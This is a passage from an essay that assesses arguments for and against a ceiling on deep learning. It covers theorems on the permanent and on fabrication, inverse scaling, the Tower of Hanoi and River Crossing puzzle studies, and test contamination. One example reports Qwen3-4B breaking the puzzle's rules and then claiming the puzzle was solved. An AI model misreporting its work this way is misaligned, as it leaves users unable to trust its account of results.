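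But it is possible to prove limits for wide classes. The 9/4 theorem is one example, and the day before OpenAI released it, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that this second result concerns the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, and it can be computed quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs show that any method of computing it using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

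A pessimist who hopes that AI itself will soon prove a ceiling on AI would still need an exact definition of "reasoning as well as a person". Mathematicians can define the permanent exactly in one line, but nobody can define human-level reasoning that way. Even a proof that P ≠ NP, which Aaronson now feels "is not far", would not supply the definition. It would show that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast general method, but leave open whether the work people do includes the hard cases.

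### How five leading arguments score

The table applies the seven conditions to four theorems and to Yann LeCun's argument that errors pile up as a language model writes. Each is assessed as a case for a ceiling on deep learning, although some of the theorists claimed less.

| Condition | Transformers answering in one pass | Diagonal argument | Fabrication by calibrated models | Human behaviour too hard to learn | Errors that pile up |
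|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Property of every member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, models can recover from errors |
| Binds in practice | Not at any known length | No | Yes, for rare facts | Not shown | Only if errors go uncorrected |
| Nothing false about people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
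| No escape | No, chain of thought | No, declining to answer | No, declining or looking things up | Yes, for any learning method | No, checking each step |
| Advance prediction | In part | No | Yes | Too vague | Yes, but too pessimistic |

Kalai and Vempala's theorem on fabrication comes closest to making a principled case for a ceiling. It gives a minimum rate of fabrication and predicts which kind of facts a model will get wrong. But a model can get below that rate by declining to answer or looking things up, so the theorem is a poor argument for a ceiling on deep learning, though it is very useful to anyone building a language model.

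The argument that human behaviour is too hard to learn, by contrast, applies to every learning method, but nobody has connected its hard cases to anything people do. Critics could improve the argument by defining one human ability precisely and showing that learning it takes more examples than any developer could collect. Such a proof would be less dramatic than one about all of human behaviour, but much harder for an optimist to dismiss.

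LeCun's argument is the only one of the five that fails because a premise is false of existing models. This is partly a strength, since the premise was definite enough for people to check.

### What would optimists have to show?

A principled case for optimism also has to define which systems count as deep learning and what capability they are predicted to reach. Counting every future system that contains a neural network makes the prediction more likely to come true but less informative. "Human-level" also needs a standard of reliability, because a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may be excellent at drafting letters but useless for flying aircraft.

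The optimist also has to show that a network of practical size could do the task, that training could find the right weights, and that there would be enough data and computing power. Universal approximation theorems support only the first claim, and they don't guarantee that the network would be a practical size. The human brain is better evidence, since it is a network of cells that does everything a person does on about 20 watts. But evolution and childhood learning produced it, so it doesn't show that gradient descent could find an equivalent.

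Shannon's theorem is a good example of principled optimism. Shannon proved that reliable codes exist for every rate below a channel's capacity, but he had no practical way to build or decode good ones. Engineers took 45 years to come within a decibel of the limit, with the turbo codes of 1993. An optimist in 1950 could rightly have said that much better codes were possible, but could not have used the theorem to predict when they would arrive. Deep learning has no comparable theorem for working out which human abilities training can reach.

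An optimistic argument can also prove too much. If networks could learn anything given enough examples, they would learn hidden parities, but training fails on all but the smallest. The optimist must therefore explain why the remaining human abilities are easier to learn than parity. One plausible answer is that human skills consist of parts that are useful separately, so training can reward partial progress. Researchers can test whether this is true of each task.

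Optimists should also say in advance what would change their minds, because the claim that scaling will fix a failure eventually is compatible with any result. They could forecast, for example, that error on a particular task will fall below 2 per cent before computing power has grown a hundredfold.

### Error curves that level off

When a failure persists, the first thing to check is whether the error rate is still falling. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of a set of problems wrong. Its error rate might shrink by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in computing power, or it might fall towards a floor of 10 per cent.

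| Computing power | Error without a floor | Error with a floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| 1,000 | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 11.4% |

The errors with and without a floor are almost impossible to tell apart after a hundredfold increase. The ratio of each error to the one before is more revealing. It stays at 0.71 without a floor, but with one it rises from 0.70 to 0.84 by the fifth row, because each tenfold increase removes a smaller share of the remaining errors.

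A floor can also come from the test. If 6 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 6 per cent errors, so someone has to check the answers first. A floor may also be specific to one way of training. If a new training method gets below it, the floor was not permanent. If models with different designs, data and training methods all level off at the same error rate, the cause is more likely to be something they share.

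Language models sometimes get worse at a task as they get bigger. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks. They offered a top prize of $100,000 for a convincing and important example, but awarded only third prizes, to 11 tasks. One task asked for a version of a famous saying that ends in a different word. Bigger models had memorised more sayings and were more likely to give the usual ending. Another told the model to treat π as 462 and asked for its first digit, and bigger models tended to answer 3.

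This looked like strong evidence for pessimists, because these failures seemed to get worse with scale. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the 11 tasks on larger models, up to PaLM with 540 billion parameters, which took five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six others, it fell and then rose again. They suggested that such tasks contain an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. Showing the models a worked example or letting them reason step by step helped further.

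The reversal shows that a trend across several model sizes is weak evidence of a lasting failure unless someone can explain the trend, though it doesn't prove that the other four trends would also have reversed. Where the explanation is a distractor, we should expect a reversal once models become good enough at the real task.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported a collapse in performance, which can look more decisive than a slow decline. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of people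 have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.

Each model got 25 attempts at each size. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. When they were given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

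In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in how Shojaee and colleagues scored River Crossing. They marked models wrong for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that models cut their Hanoi answers short because the full lists of moves are so long. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

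The first objection is decisive for the impossible puzzles, but the second is weaker. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a full solution for up to 12 disks fits into the 64,000-token allowance, yet most models failed before nine disks. He acknowledges the gap and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have memorized it.

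Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the last. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so length did not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

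So the sudden collapse on River Crossing was largely an error in the test, but the weakness on the Tower of Hanoi was real. This weakness is even plainer in smaller models. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven disks, then broke the rules by putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Its final output described the puzzle as solved after 63 moves, although the shortest solution takes 127.

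Neither result establishes a ceiling. Shojaee and colleagues tested a handful of models from one period and did not show that the collapse follows from a property all such models share. They also acknowledge that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. People would probably lose their place too if they had to recite 255 moves without touching the disks. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with no errors in the final sequence. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers.

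### Fresh variants and fixed tests

Shojaee and colleagues had good reason to use puzzles, since published exams may be in the models' training data. They compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was slightly easier, but the models did worse. The presence of the 2024 exam in the training data would explain this.

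The same comparison can show whether developers have fixed a weakness or only its published examples. Researchers write new problems that people find as hard as the old ones, then test each new model on both sets. The weakness is going away if scores rise on both sets, but remains if they rise only on the old one. The new problems must not be harder, because a model that failed them for that reason would seem to have memorised the old ones.

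Critics and optimists should agree in advance on the test, including how it will be marked, how much time the system gets and which tools it may use. Otherwise each side can choose its examples after seeing the results.

After Alexander won his bet about image generators, Marcus made a prediction that comes close to this standard. He attributes failures of compositionality to inherent limitations of language models, so he expects them to remain easy to find when 2027 ends, and he offered Alexander a new bet.

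The prediction has a date, more than a year away as of December 2026, and it requires new examples, so developers can't refute it by training on old ones. But it doesn't define "easy to find". The half-dozen failures he found in ChatGPT 4o in under an hour, and called "evident even to a teenager", would make a reasonable standard. Suppose a critic tries 60 prompts in an hour. If the system fails on 1 per cent of them, the critic has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one counterexample, but almost no chance of finding six. If it fails on 10 per cent, the chance of finding six or more is slightly better than even. A fair test would count the failures rather than stop at the first.

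It would also need a limit on how complicated the prompts can be, since anyone would fail to illustrate a long enough description. Some human illustrators should work from the same prompts for comparison, and the judges should not know who or what made each picture.

If critics can still find six failures an hour at the end of 2027, Marcus's forecast will have been right. His explanation would still need more evidence, because the same failures could come from too little training on complicated scenes. Researchers could test this by training several models of different designs on many more such scenes and seeing whether the failure rate on new scenes stops falling. If critics can hardly find any failures at the end of 2027, either the limitations were not inherent or they did not apply to the kind of system in use by then.
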